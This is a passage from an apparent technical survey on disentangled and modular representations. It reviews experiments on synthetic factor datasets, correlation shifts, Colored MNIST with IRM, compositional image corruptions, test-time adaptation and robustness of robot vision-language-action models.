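The second premise is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) connects it to the assumption behind image pairs, that natural changes affect only a few factors at a time. This is plausible for two frames from one camera, but less so for a move from Africa to America, which changed both the species and the scenery. Whether the hypothesis holds is an empirical question that no theorem settles.

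Whether the third premise holds depends on identifiability. Without extra information, such as pairs, interventions or suitable tasks, the learner may build modules for $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a change in brightness then affects both.

When all three premises hold, the saving can be large. Suppose 20 habitats influence which of 15 species appears. A causal model stores the frequency of each habitat, which takes 19 free numbers, and the frequency of each species within each habitat, which takes 280. If researchers then move their cameras to a different mix of habitats, only the 19 habitat numbers change. A model that instead stores the frequency of each species, and of each habitat within each species, also has 299 free numbers, but in general all of them change. The estimation error grows roughly in proportion to the number of values estimated, so the second model needs about 16 times as many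 new examples for the same error. Bengio and colleagues also showed that the expected gradient is zero for any module that is still correct, so on average training does not change that module, even when the learner has no information about which module changed.

Rémi Le Priol and colleagues tested the last step in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020). They argued from convergence rates for gradient methods that adaptation speed depends on how far the parameters have to move, which needn't match the number of modules that change. For models of one cause and one effect, they proved that the causal model has a large advantage when the cause's distribution changes. The reverse model sometimes adapts faster when the effect's mechanism changes.

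In a small example, a camera takes half of its frames at night, and an animal appears in 10% of day frames and 20% of night frames. The causal model stores the share of night frames and the two animal rates. The reverse model stores the overall animal rate (15%) and the share of night frames among frames with an animal (67%) and without one (47%). Each model stores its numbers as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

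| Change | Squared distance, causal model | Squared distance, reverse model |
|---|---|---|
| Night frames rise from 50% to 90% | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| Bait raises both animal rates to 90% | 32.2 | 16.0 |

The bait changes a single mechanism, as the hypothesis requires. But two numbers have to change a lot in the causal model, whereas in the reverse model one changes a lot and the others change slightly. So a correct decomposition and a sparse change don't together guarantee faster adaptation. This also weakens Bengio and colleagues' proposal to use adaptation speed to discover the causal direction.

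The argument and its test both concern distribution shift, with correct labels and accurate measurements during adaptation. Fog would count as a sparse change, because it alters only the mechanism that turns a scene into a picture. But the encoder has to undo that mechanism, so it would need retraining, and it may be the largest module in the system. Wrong labels could require less retraining. If annotators confuse 15 species at rates that depend only on the true species, a table with 210 free numbers describes their mistakes, and a modular system could relearn that table alone. It would need some correctly labelled examples to tell a change in the annotators from a change in the animals.

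## Experiments on images built from known factors

The proofs make assumptions about data that nobody can check on ordinary photographs. A camera-trap picture has no record of the fog's thickness or the animal's angle, so researchers can't tell whether a model's representation has captured them. They also can't photograph the same coyote in the same pose at noon and at midnight to change only the lighting. They therefore build datasets in which they set every factor themselves.

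Studies repeatedly use three such collections. dSprites contains small black-and-white images of simple figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Shapes3D contains 480,000 images of an object in a coloured room, generated from six factors. MPI3D, the subject of *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), contains photographs of real objects on a robotic finger and rendered images of the same set-up. All three include every combination of factor values, so researchers can leave any of the combinations out of training and test a model on them.

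Known factors also let researchers measure disentanglement. For the FactorVAE score, one factor stays fixed while the others vary, and the score is high if the fixed factor can be identified from the code. The DCI score is high if each coordinate of the code helps predict only one factor.

This control makes the data unrealistically tidy. The factors in all three collections are independent, and nothing hides the object. Failure on these images counts heavily against a method, since wildlife photographs are harder in nearly every respect, but a method may succeed only because the data is tidy. Most of the experiments also leave the images and labels uncorrupted, so they test how quickly a model learns or how well it handles distribution shift rather than corruption.

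### Solving puzzles with fewer examples

The clearest benefit of disentanglement in these experiments is faster learning. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues measured it in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), using puzzles like those in intelligence tests, made from modified dSprites and Shapes3D images. Each puzzle has a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and six candidate answers. One to three factors stay constant along each row (every object might be red, for example), and the right answer continues the pattern.

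They trained 360 encoders without factor labels, using several methods, settings and random starting points. They then trained ten networks on top of each encoder to solve the puzzles, 3,600 in total. Most encoders produced codes with enough information to rebuild the images well, so differences in puzzle accuracy should mainly reflect how the codes arranged that information.

In the first 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled codes were more accurate, and the FactorVAE score predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. By the end of training, the disentanglement scores were no longer strongly related to accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted it better. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the advantage lasted for up to 640,000 puzzles. That is a lot of puzzles, though only a fifth of the 3.2 million in the full run.

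Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with encoders trained on image pairs and again found a benefit only with small samples. This fits Lachapelle and colleagues' theory, since the rules of the puzzles use few factors. An earlier large study had used a much simpler task and found no evidence that disentanglement reduced the number of samples needed.

### Unseen combinations and unseen values

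*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), by Milton Montero and colleagues, tested whether a code with separate coordinates for factors such as shape and size helps a model handle new combinations, such as large hearts after training on small hearts and large squares. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), the study compared three classes of VAE on dSprites and Shapes3D. Disentangled codes were easier to interpret and reduced the number of examples needed for some tasks, but they didn't improve generalisation. Montero and colleagues suggested that disentanglement is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient.

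Their test was fairly lenient. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out that they excluded only one corner of the grid, so a test image could match training images in all but one of the relevant factors. This makes the failures stronger evidence of poor generalization. However, they judged the models by the images the decoder rebuilt, so a model might have encoded a large heart correctly and then drawn it badly.

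*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes more recent work by Montero and colleagues, which found that a model can score high on disentanglement and still fail on new combinations when factors interact. Shape and rotation interact, for instance, because turning a heart changes its outline and turning a circle doesn't, so a model that has learned what rotation does to one shape hasn't necessarily learned what it does to another.

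Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested encoders instead of decoders. They trained more than 2,000 models to state the value of every factor in an image. The models covered 17 approaches, including unsupervised disentanglement, training on image pairs, ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on ImageNet. About 30% of each dataset was available for training, with three kinds of gap:

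- For composition, every value of each factor appears in training, but some combinations don't.
- For interpolation, some values are missing from the middle of a factor's range.
- For extrapolation, values beyond a threshold are missing. In dSprites, the training images have horizontal positions 0 to 24, and the test includes positions 25 to 31.

The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It generally fell for all three kinds of gap, whatever the approach, and it fell most on MPI3D. Rendered MPI3D images were about as difficult as the photographs, so realism wasn't the main problem. Shapes3D was easier, except for extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suspect it was easier because its floor, wall and object stay in nearly the same places, so a model can read each colour from a fixed spot.

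When a factor's value was outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it. For an object at position 30, a model trained on positions 0 to 24 might predict 20. Training on images with added noise, blur, shearing and erased patches did not significantly improve extrapolation on average.

However, when only one factor was out of range, the models' errors were mostly in that factor. They predicted the others almost as well as usual, though less consistently. This is some of the best support for the hope that a change to one part of a problem will leave the other parts working. The pattern doesn't depend on disentanglement training, because networks trained in other ways also showed it.

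### A better code or a better encoder

In Schott and colleagues' study, disentanglement models with more disentangled codes tended to score higher on the gaps, with a correlation of 0.63. Overall, though, the disentanglement models did worse than ordinary supervised networks. To find out why, Schott and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the true factor values, with signs reversed in some runs, to the small network that normally takes the code as input. This network scored above 0.99 on every gap, so the errors must come mainly from the encoder, which gives the wrong codes to images with unfamiliar factor values.

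This check favors disentanglement because the small network only had to copy numbers or change their signs. The theorem about image pairs also allows nonlinear scales, which would be harder to read beyond their training range.

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) separated the code from the encoder in a more realistic setting. They rendered a million images of a robot finger and a cube, varying seven factors such as joint angles and the cube's position and colour, and took 1,809 photographs of the real robot. The finger can hide the cube, and because it can't pass through the cube, the factors are not all independent.

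Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs on the rendered images, half of them using pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs produced highly disentangled codes, as the impossibility theorem for unlabelled images would suggest. They then trained small predictors to read the factors from each code, and tested them on images that were new either to the predictor only or to both the predictor and the encoder. The error measure excluded the cube's colour, so it shows how much a change of colour worsened predictions of the other factors.

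| Test images | New to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error | Benefit of training the encoder with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, with cube colours new to the predictor | No | Strong for tree-based predictors, mild for neural networks | None |
| Rendered, with cube colours new to both | Yes | Weaker | Significant |
| Photographs of the real robot | Yes | Minor at best | Significant |

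Disentanglement helps a predictor ignore a colour it was not trained on, as long as the encoder was trained on that colour. Tree-based predictors benefit most because they split on one coordinate at a time, whereas a neural network can learn to separate some of the mixed factors itself. When the images are also new to the encoder, how disentangled the code is matters much less than whether the encoder still works on them.

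Training with noise improved the encoder itself. Models trained this way on rendered images alone estimated the cube's position in real photographs with an average error below 5% of the range on each axis. The noise combined fine grain with broad patches of light and dark that Dittadi and colleagues had designed to resemble the real lighting, so the training images partly matched the test conditions.

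### When factors are correlated

In nature, species and background are correlated, which makes them harder to separate. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two factors whose correlation is 0.8 in training. The model receives a slightly noisy reading of each. Ordinary regression estimates a factor as 0.81 times its own reading plus 0.14 times the other one, because the other reading helps compensate for the noise. This explains 91.9% of the variance in training, but only 87.6% in a test where the factors are uncorrelated.

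Forcing the two codes to be independent, as FactorVAE does, lowers the explained variance in the same example to 69.8% in training and 65.0% in the test. The factors are correlated in training, so accurate codes for them must be correlated too.

Funke and colleagues instead require independence only among examples that share the value of one factor. In the regression example, this removes the other reading from each estimate, and the explained variance is 90.9% in both training and test. For images, the algorithm takes, say, all the examples whose left digit is a 3 and shuffles the codes for the right digit among them. As in FactorVAE, training penalises the encoder if a second network can detect the shuffling.

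Funke and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Each digit was a 3 or an 8, partly covered, and in training the two usually matched. Ordinary training and forced independence both did poorly when matches became less common, while the conditional method was more robust. The digits were partly covered because MNIST alone has too little noise to show the effect clearly. When a digit is easy to read, the neighbouring digit adds little information. This is consistent with Li's theorem about noise on an invariant feature.

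On photographs of celebrities in which most of the men smiled and most of the women did not, ordinary training failed on 49% of the rare unsmiling men, compared with 25% for the conditional method. The conditional method needs labels for the factors involved, and someone has to know in advance which correlation the model should not use.

Sreekumar and Boddeti use data in which an intervention has already broken the correlation. Their method, RepLIn, penalizes dependence between the codes of two factors, but only on the interventional examples. They tested it on the experiment with two yes-or-no factors described earlier, whose inputs are points in a plane, not images. When half of the training data was interventional, RepLIn predicted the first factor correctly for about 88% of interventional test points, compared with 74 to 77% for ERM.

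RepLIn's advantage over ERM shrinks as interventional data become rarer. When interventions made up 1% of the data and both methods gave them extra weight, RepLIn scored 78% and ERM 70%. Without the extra weight, RepLIn scored 68%. In one test from a larger experiment with five factors, RepLIn scored 95% and ERM 80% when half the data were interventional. When a tenth were, RepLIn scored 72% and ERM 74%. RepLIn requires knowing which factor the intervention set and which other factors normally cause it.

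Even a correct list of factors may be too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) studies correlations hidden within a label. In one of its datasets, the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and particular digits tend to have particular colours. Funke and colleagues' method requires the code for "even" to be independent of colour among all the even digits. But if the 8s are mostly red and the 2s mostly green, a code that distinguishes 8s from 2s also carries information about colour. The encoder therefore has to discard that distinction, which would have helped it tell odd from even.

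When Hu and Chen reversed the correlations at test time, Funke and colleagues' method scored 58.5% and ordinary training scored 79.2%. Hu and Chen's own method, CoDID, scored 85.2%. It groups the codes into clusters that should correspond to individual digits and requires independence only within each cluster. Another task was to tell working breeds of dog from pet breeds in photographs where the background was correlated with the breed. On this task, CoDID scored 68.3%, ordinary training 55.6% and Funke and colleagues' method 53.0%.

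Clustering and disentangling can damage each other. A simpler version of CoDID that clustered the digits only once scored 79.0%, while one that repeated the same kind of clustering during training scored 76.5%. Hu and Chen attribute such losses to a cycle in which wrong clusters distort the codes and the distorted codes produce worse clusters. CoDID limits this by learning weights for the shuffled codes, much as meta-reweighting learns weights for training examples. Across seven datasets, four of them sensor recordings, CoDID beat the best competing method by an average of 7.8 percentage points.

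### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM also uses coloured digits. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, then misleads the model in the test. For each digit, the procedure is:

1. Assign class 0 to the digits 0 to 4, and class 1 to the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this class with probability 25%. The result is the label that the model must predict.
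3. Choose green for label 0 and red for label 1, then switch the colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

The colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Each training environment has 25,000 images, and the test set has 10,000.

A classifier that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%, even if it recognises every digit. A quarter of the labels are flipped so that they disagree with the digit's class, and the flips can't be predicted from the digit's shape.

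In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour point to different labels, the odds that colour is right are

$$\frac{0.85}{0.15}\Big/\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.9 \text{ to } 1.$$

The most accurate rule for the pooled data therefore always follows colour. Its accuracy is 90% and 80% in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, ERM came close to this, with accuracies of 88.6%, 79.7% and 16.4%.

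IRMv1 scored 71.4% and 70.8% under the training conditions and 66.9% in the reversed test. Compared with ERM trained on the coloured images, it scored 17 percentage points lower when colour was 90% reliable and 50 points higher when the colour correlation was reversed. ERM trained on grey images scored higher still in the reversed test, at 73.0%, so removing colour by hand works better than IRM when colour is already known to be the spurious feature.

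The same paper proposes meta-IRM, which combines IRM with MAML. The model takes one or more gradient steps in one environment, and the algorithm then measures its loss in the other. The outer loop changes the starting parameters to reduce these losses and make them more equal. Unlike MAML, meta-IRM uses the starting parameters at test time without adapting them to the new environment.

It is essential to test each step in a different environment from the one used to adapt the model. When the algorithm used the same environment for both, accuracy in the reversed test fell from 70.4% to 13.6%. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% without the term that equalises the losses, and to 59.1% with the approximation that omits second derivatives.

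The table gives the accuracy in the reversed test for the original experiment and two harder versions.

| Method | Original | Half the training data | Two spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.9% | 58.5% | 13.4% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| meta-IRM | 70.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |

With half the data (12,500 images per environment), the results of IRMv1 and V-REx were closer to those of ERM. Both methods became slightly more accurate under the training conditions and less accurate when colour was misleading. Meta-IRM's accuracy fell by only about two points.

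The second spurious feature was a small patch of noise whose position and size depended on the label. In one training environment, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and the patch 80%. In the other, the two rates were swapped. Consider a rule that follows colour and patch when they agree, and otherwise follows shape. If the two clues err independently, the rule is right

$$0.9\times0.8 + 0.26\times0.75 = 91.5\%$$

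of the time in both environments, where 0.26 is the chance that the clues disagree. Swapping the rates makes no difference to this rule, so it looks invariant. When both clues agree with the label only 10% of the time, it is right 14.5% of the time, close to what IRMv1 and V-REx scored. This is the problem that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified in theory, with as many spurious features as environments.

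Meta-IRM avoided the collapse, but its 54.5% accuracy is only a little better than guessing. It did not exceed 58.1% even when both clues were reliable, so its predictions were stable across conditions partly because they were never very accurate.

Colored MNIST favours IRM partly because some of its labels are deliberately flipped. The flips make shape a weaker clue than colour, so ERM can reduce its error by relying on colour. If only 10% of the labels were flipped, shape would agree with the label 90% of the time and colour 85%. The most accurate rule for the pooled data would then follow shape, and it would work equally well in the reversed test. Colour is the better clue only when more than 15% of the labels are flipped. Below that rate, a network might still learn colour first because it is easier to detect, but more data would no longer push it towards colour.

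The flips also occur at the same rate in both training environments, so the relation between shape and label is invariant. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that IRMv1 became less accurate as the gap between the two rates grew to five percentage points, while meta-IRM stayed accurate.

In a text version of the test, punctuation replaces colour as the spurious clue to whether a sentence is positive or negative. The results suggest that the label flips matter in practice. ERM scored 30.7% in the reversed test when 25% of the labels were flipped, and 56.2% when none were. A rule based on punctuation alone would score 10% in both cases, so ERM relied on punctuation less when the labels were clean.

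## Experiments with corrupted images

Researchers can corrupt images by computer, so they know exactly how each one was damaged and what the original looked like. This lets them test the least certain premise of the argument for simpler subtasks, which is that damage to an image affects only a few parts of a model.

### One module per corruption

Rain on the lens, fog and low sun may all corrupt the same camera-trap picture. Nobody can collect training images of every such combination, since even six corruptions, applied in every possible order, give 1,950 combinations of two or more. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network can learn each corruption separately and then handle combinations.

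Their six corruptions were changed contrast, blur, impulse noise (random pixels), inverted colours, rotation by 90 degrees and a swirl. Together with the clean images, these made seven training conditions. The test used 160 unseen combinations: all 30 ordered pairs, 40 combinations of three corruptions, and 30 each of four, five and six. Order matters because blurring a noisy image smooths the noise, while noise added to a blurred image stays sharp. They ran the test on handwritten characters (EMNIST, 47 classes), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10, ten classes) and faces (FaceScrub, 388 people), and compared three methods:

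- ERM trained one network on all seven conditions together, which amounts to ordinary data augmentation.
- Contrastive training added a penalty that pulls together the network's features for the same image under different corruptions.
- The modular method first trained a network on clean images and froze it. For each corruption, it then trained a small module, inserted between two layers, to turn the features of a corrupted image back into those of the clean one. At test time it applied the modules for whichever corruptions the image had.

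Let $z_r^{(i)}$ be the features of image $i$ under corruption $r$, and let $\mathrm{sim}$ be the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. For two corruptions $r$ and $s$ of the same image, the contrastive penalty is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^{(i)},z_s^{(i)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{d}\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^{(i)},z_d^{(k)})/\tau\big)},$$

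where the sum runs over the other images in the batch under every corruption, and $\tau$ is a constant. The penalty is small when the two versions of image $i$ resemble each other more than they resemble other images. This is a favourable test for invariance. IRM has to infer what stays the same from environment labels, whereas here the network sees the same image under every condition.

All three methods came close to clean-image accuracy on the single corruptions used in training. ERM and contrastive training did far better than guessing on images with two corruptions, but rarely beat guessing on images with five or six. Contrastive training improved only slightly on ERM. The modular method had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except faces with two corruptions, where contrastive training was slightly ahead.

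Lost information explains only part of the decline in accuracy. Inverting an image's colours and rotating it lose no information because both are exactly reversible, yet neither ERM nor contrastive training reached clean-image accuracy on any pair.

Mason and colleagues also measured how much corruptions changed the response of each neuron in the last hidden layer. One neuron was almost invariant to changed contrast and to blur separately, but not to both together. Its response to its preferred class was 1.00 on clean images, 0.998 with changed contrast, 0.955 with blur and 0.638 with both. On the handwritten characters, invariance to the training corruptions had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations. Accuracy was high when the response to a combination resembled the response to at least one of its component corruptions. The other datasets mostly showed the same pattern,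 although for ERM on CIFAR-10, invariance to the training corruptions was associated with higher accuracy.

The comparison favours the modular method because it is the only one of the three that is told which corruptions each test image has. Some of its advantage may come from that information rather than from the modules. It also needs a clean copy of every corrupted training image, which is easy to provide when a computer adds the corruption but usually impossible when the images come from a fogged camera.

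The modular method's results varied much more between random starting points, mainly because the procedure for placing the modules chose different layers. Positions that worked equally well on a single corruption could perform very differently on combinations of corruptions. The main results come from the one of three starting points that Mason and colleagues selected as the most instructive. With another starting point, the modular method did substantially worse on faces.

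Another modular design repaired the image itself with a chain of autoencoders, one for each corruption. It did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions, partly because the order of the repairs matters, but it often beat every other method on images with more. The best way to divide the work among modules may therefore depend on how badly the images are corrupted.

### Choosing the right part

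A practical system would have to choose its modules itself, and corruption can interfere with that choice. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, measured this problem in a related setting. They started with eight expert networks, each trained on one dataset, such as traffic signs, house numbers or satellite pictures. To save memory, they averaged the experts' parameters into one network. Their method, ReTeX, predicts the correction that turns this merged network back into a particular expert.

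ReTeX first has to decide which expert an image needs. For each dataset $t$, it stores the average features $\mu_t$ of 64 reference images and the main directions in which those features vary, as the columns of a matrix $V_t$. For a new image with features $z$, it calculates

$$R_t(z) = \big\|(I - V_tV_t^\top)(z-\mu_t)\big\|,$$

the part of the image's difference from the average that those directions can't account for. It then chooses the dataset with the smallest value.

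| Test images | Right expert chosen | Accuracy, ReTeX chooses | Accuracy, right expert given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.9% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Pixelated | 98.5% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Motion blur | 96.5% | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.1% | 71.6% | 77.3% |
| Impulse noise | 81.8% | 70.6% | 80.5% |

Impulse noise lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points when ReTeX chose the expert and by 12 when it was given the right one. Choosing the wrong expert therefore caused more than two fifths of the loss. Pixelation hardly affected either the choice of expert or the experts' accuracy. AdaMerging, which uses one merged network for every image, lost 24 points to impulse noise, only slightly more than ReTeX, but ReTeX was far more accurate on both clean and noisy images.

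These experts specialise in datasets, not corruptions, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably a system could detect fog or blur and select the matching module. Detecting strong noise might be easier than recognising a traffic sign through it. But if an image had several corruptions, the system would have to choose several modules correctly, and possibly apply them in the right order.

### Adjusting to the damage at test time

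A model might avoid this choice by adjusting itself to the images it meets. In adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which Marvin Zhang and colleagues presented in 2021, a model learns to adapt from a batch of unlabelled images that share an environment. During training, each batch $x_1,\dots,x_K$ comes from one environment $e$, such as one type of corruption. An adaptation rule $h$ with its own parameters $\phi$ changes the model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'_e$, and the labels serve only to score the result:

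$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \sum_e \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f_{\theta'_e}(x_k),y_k\big),\qquad \theta'_e = h_\phi(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K).$$

ARM resembles MAML, except that its inner step needs no labels. One version of ARM summarises the batch in a short code and gives it to the classifier as an extra input. Another recalculates the averages and variances that the network uses to rescale its features.

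A batch of pictures can reveal corruption that a single picture can't. Suppose haze changes every brightness value $x$ to $0.5x+0.4$. One pale picture might show haze or a pale animal, but if 50 pictures are all pale, haze is the likelier explanation. Subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation then removes the 0.4 and the 0.5 exactly. The same calculation can't remove independent noise in each pixel, because the average and standard deviation don't reveal which pixels the noise brightened and which it darkened.

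Zhang and colleagues reported gains of 1 to 4 percentage points over earlier methods on several image-classification problems, including small photographs corrupted in ways not seen in training. ARM depends on the images in each batch being taken under the same conditions. A batch that mixes foggy pictures from one camera with clear ones from another would give misleading averages.

Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, can adapt a network using a single test image. During training, the network learns both to name the object in a picture and to tell how many quarter turns the picture has been rotated. At test time, the method rotates the new image by a known amount and trains the network for a few steps to predict the rotation. This changes the layers that both tasks share. The network then names the object.

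On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, this method lowered the error rate from about 50% to about 46% when the network was reset for each image. When the network kept its updates across a stream of images with the same noise, the error rate fell to about 26%, so most of the benefit came from repeated exposure to one kind of corruption. The second task also has to suit the corruption. If the corruption is a quarter turn, as in one of Mason and colleagues' conditions, the method would treat a sideways picture as upright and train on wrong answers.

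### Features trained for several tasks

Test-time training uses a second task to adapt a network after it encounters corrupted images. Learning several tasks together might also make the network's features more robust from the start, because features that serve many purposes may rely less on any one fragile clue. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, using street scenes (Cityscapes) and indoor scenes (NYUv2). The tasks were to divide the image into labelled regions, estimate the distance to each point and, for indoor scenes, the direction each surface faces.

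The researchers trained networks on clean images, either for one task or for all of them. They then froze the shared layers and retrained only the final, task-specific layers on images with noise, blur and weather effects. The main measure was how much of its performance on clean images each network retained. Retraining on corrupted images tests whether the shared features still contain the necessary information, which is an easier test than handling types of corruption absent from training.

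Whether multi-task or single-task training did better depended on the task, the network and the dataset. On street scenes, multi-task features withstood corruption better for both tasks with SegNet. With DeepLabV3+, the other network, they did better for distance but slightly worse for regions. On indoor scenes, multi-task features did better with DeepLabV3+, while single-task features did better on average with SegNet. No type of corruption consistently favoured either kind of training, and special methods for balancing the tasks gave no consistent advantage.

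Indoors with DeepLabV3+, the multi-task network trained on the plain sum of the losses retained more of its clean performance than the single-task networks but still did worse on corrupted images. Its labelled regions overlapped less with the correct ones (0.364 compared with 0.379, on a scale from 0 to 1), and its distance errors were larger. A version that weighted the tasks by their estimated uncertainty did slightly better than the single-task networks on both measures.

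These tasks run in parallel, whereas in the parity tree each answer is an input to the next subtask. The results are therefore weak evidence about subtask supervision in general, but they suggest that extra labels alone won't reliably make features resistant to corruption.

### Separating the task from the view

Robots need to perform the same action when the camera moves or the light changes. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DILL, a method that separates what is happening in a scene from how the scene looks.

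DILL first trains two encoders on short clips of robots at work. The task encoder's matching pairs are copies of the same clip with two different alterations, such as a new viewpoint and a new background, while the domain encoder's are two different clips with the same alteration. A further penalty discourages the two encoders' codes from sharing information. The robot's model then learns to predict the task code of the next few frames and to keep its description of the current frame separate from the domain code. The encoders are needed only for training.

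The first experiment deliberately made viewing angle a spurious feature. In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the model was trained on five tasks viewed only from the left and five viewed only from the right, then tested with the views swapped.

| Training | Success, original views | Success, swapped views | Did a task associated with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 68% | 0% | 73% |
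| Imitation with altered clips | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Prediction of ordinary future codes | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The model trained by plain imitation mostly ignored the instruction and did a task associated with the view. Adding the altered clips improved performance on the original tasks but hardly reduced this error, and predicting ordinary codes of the future didn't fix it either. Separating the codes did much more to reduce it. The prediction step mainly restored performance on the original views, while slightly lowering it on the swapped ones.

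The second test, LIBERO-Plus, changed the images without any planned correlation between task and view. Kim and colleagues again included a control with the same architecture and altered clips but without the separation. The strongest outside competitor was OpenVLA-OFT.

| Model | No change | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
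| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
| Altered clips only | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

DILL and the control performed almost equally well without visual changes, so DILL's 31-point lead under those changes can't come from the altered clips alone. But the control trained on those clips only in the first stage. Both models then trained on the original LIBERO demonstrations, and the control's 6.3% success with sensor noise suggests that it retained little resistance by the end. A stronger control would also train on altered LIBERO demonstrations.

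DILL's advantage was also uneven. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new lighting and backgrounds, and it had a higher average when the tests included changes to the instructions, object layout and robot's starting position (55.8% compared with 50.8%). Kim and colleagues designed DILL to ignore visual changes, but this gave no protection against reworded instructions, with which it succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

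On a real robot arm, DILL succeeded in 83.8% of trials with types of visual change seen in training, and in 82.0% with new types such as cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter in the foreground. Plain imitation succeeded in 48.3% and 64.0%. These results suggest that the separation also works for types of change that weren't used to learn it. But the real-robot comparison didn't include the control with altered clips, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the separation.

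### How varied the pairs must be

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves when a separation of this general kind is possible. Its method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts the code of one observation from the code of another without rebuilding any pixels. The true state of the scene has an invariant part $z_H$, such as the position of a cube, and a varying part $z_L$, such as viewpoint and lighting. The proof assumes that both parts are normally distributed and change over time in a linear way.

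Under these assumptions, prediction alone recovers the state up to a rotation (or reflection). This leaves the same ambiguity as in the rotated code of animal size and brightness. The invariant half of the learned code may still be a mixture,

$$r_H = A_{11}z_H + A_{12}z_L.$$

The method then uses pairs of observations with the same $z_H$. Their values of $r_H$ differ by $A_{12}$ times the change in $z_L$. If $r_H$ has to be the same within every pair, and the pairs together vary $z_L$ in every direction, then $A_{12}$ must be zero. Because the whole transformation is a rotation, the varying half of the code can't contain any of $z_H$ either.

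In practice the agreement is only approximate. If the squared disagreement averages at most $\varepsilon$, and the mean squared change in $z_L$ is at least $\mu$ in every direction, then

$$\|A_{12}\| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\mu=1$, the leakage is at most 0.1. If the lighting hardly varies between the paired images, so that $\mu$ is also 0.01, the bound rises to 1. With one invariant and one varying factor, every rotation satisfies that bound, so it guarantees nothing. A large set of pairs can have the same problem. If the light always dims by the same amount as the camera moves, some combination of the two never changes, and the method can't distinguish it from the cube's position.

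Hua and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic systems and robot manipulation support their theory. The theory, like the earlier theorem about image pairs, doesn't cover fog that hides the object.

### Augmentation and pretraining

The simplest alternative is to train an undivided model on damaged images. This augmentation was often effective in these experiments. In Mason and colleagues' study, ERM was nearly as accurate on corruptions included in training as on clean images, and adding noise during training helped Dittadi and colleagues' encoders work on real photographs. Augmentation needs neither a module selector nor matched pairs. It is weaker against unfamiliar corruptions, to a degree that depends on how much they actually differ from those used in training.

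Mintun and colleagues measured this similarity using the features of a trained network. They compared each test corruption with the closest augmented images, because a wide range of augmentations can help even if only a few of them resemble the corruption. Networks usually made fewer errors on a corruption when some of their training augmentations closely resembled it. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore partly reflect the similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions.

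The same concern applies to DILL, whose encoders were trained on changes of viewpoint, lighting, background and sensor noise, the same four changes used in the main comparison. Familiarity with these changes can't explain the gap between DILL and the control with altered clips, because the control was trained on the same kinds of change. It may explain part of DILL's lead over models that were never trained on those clips.

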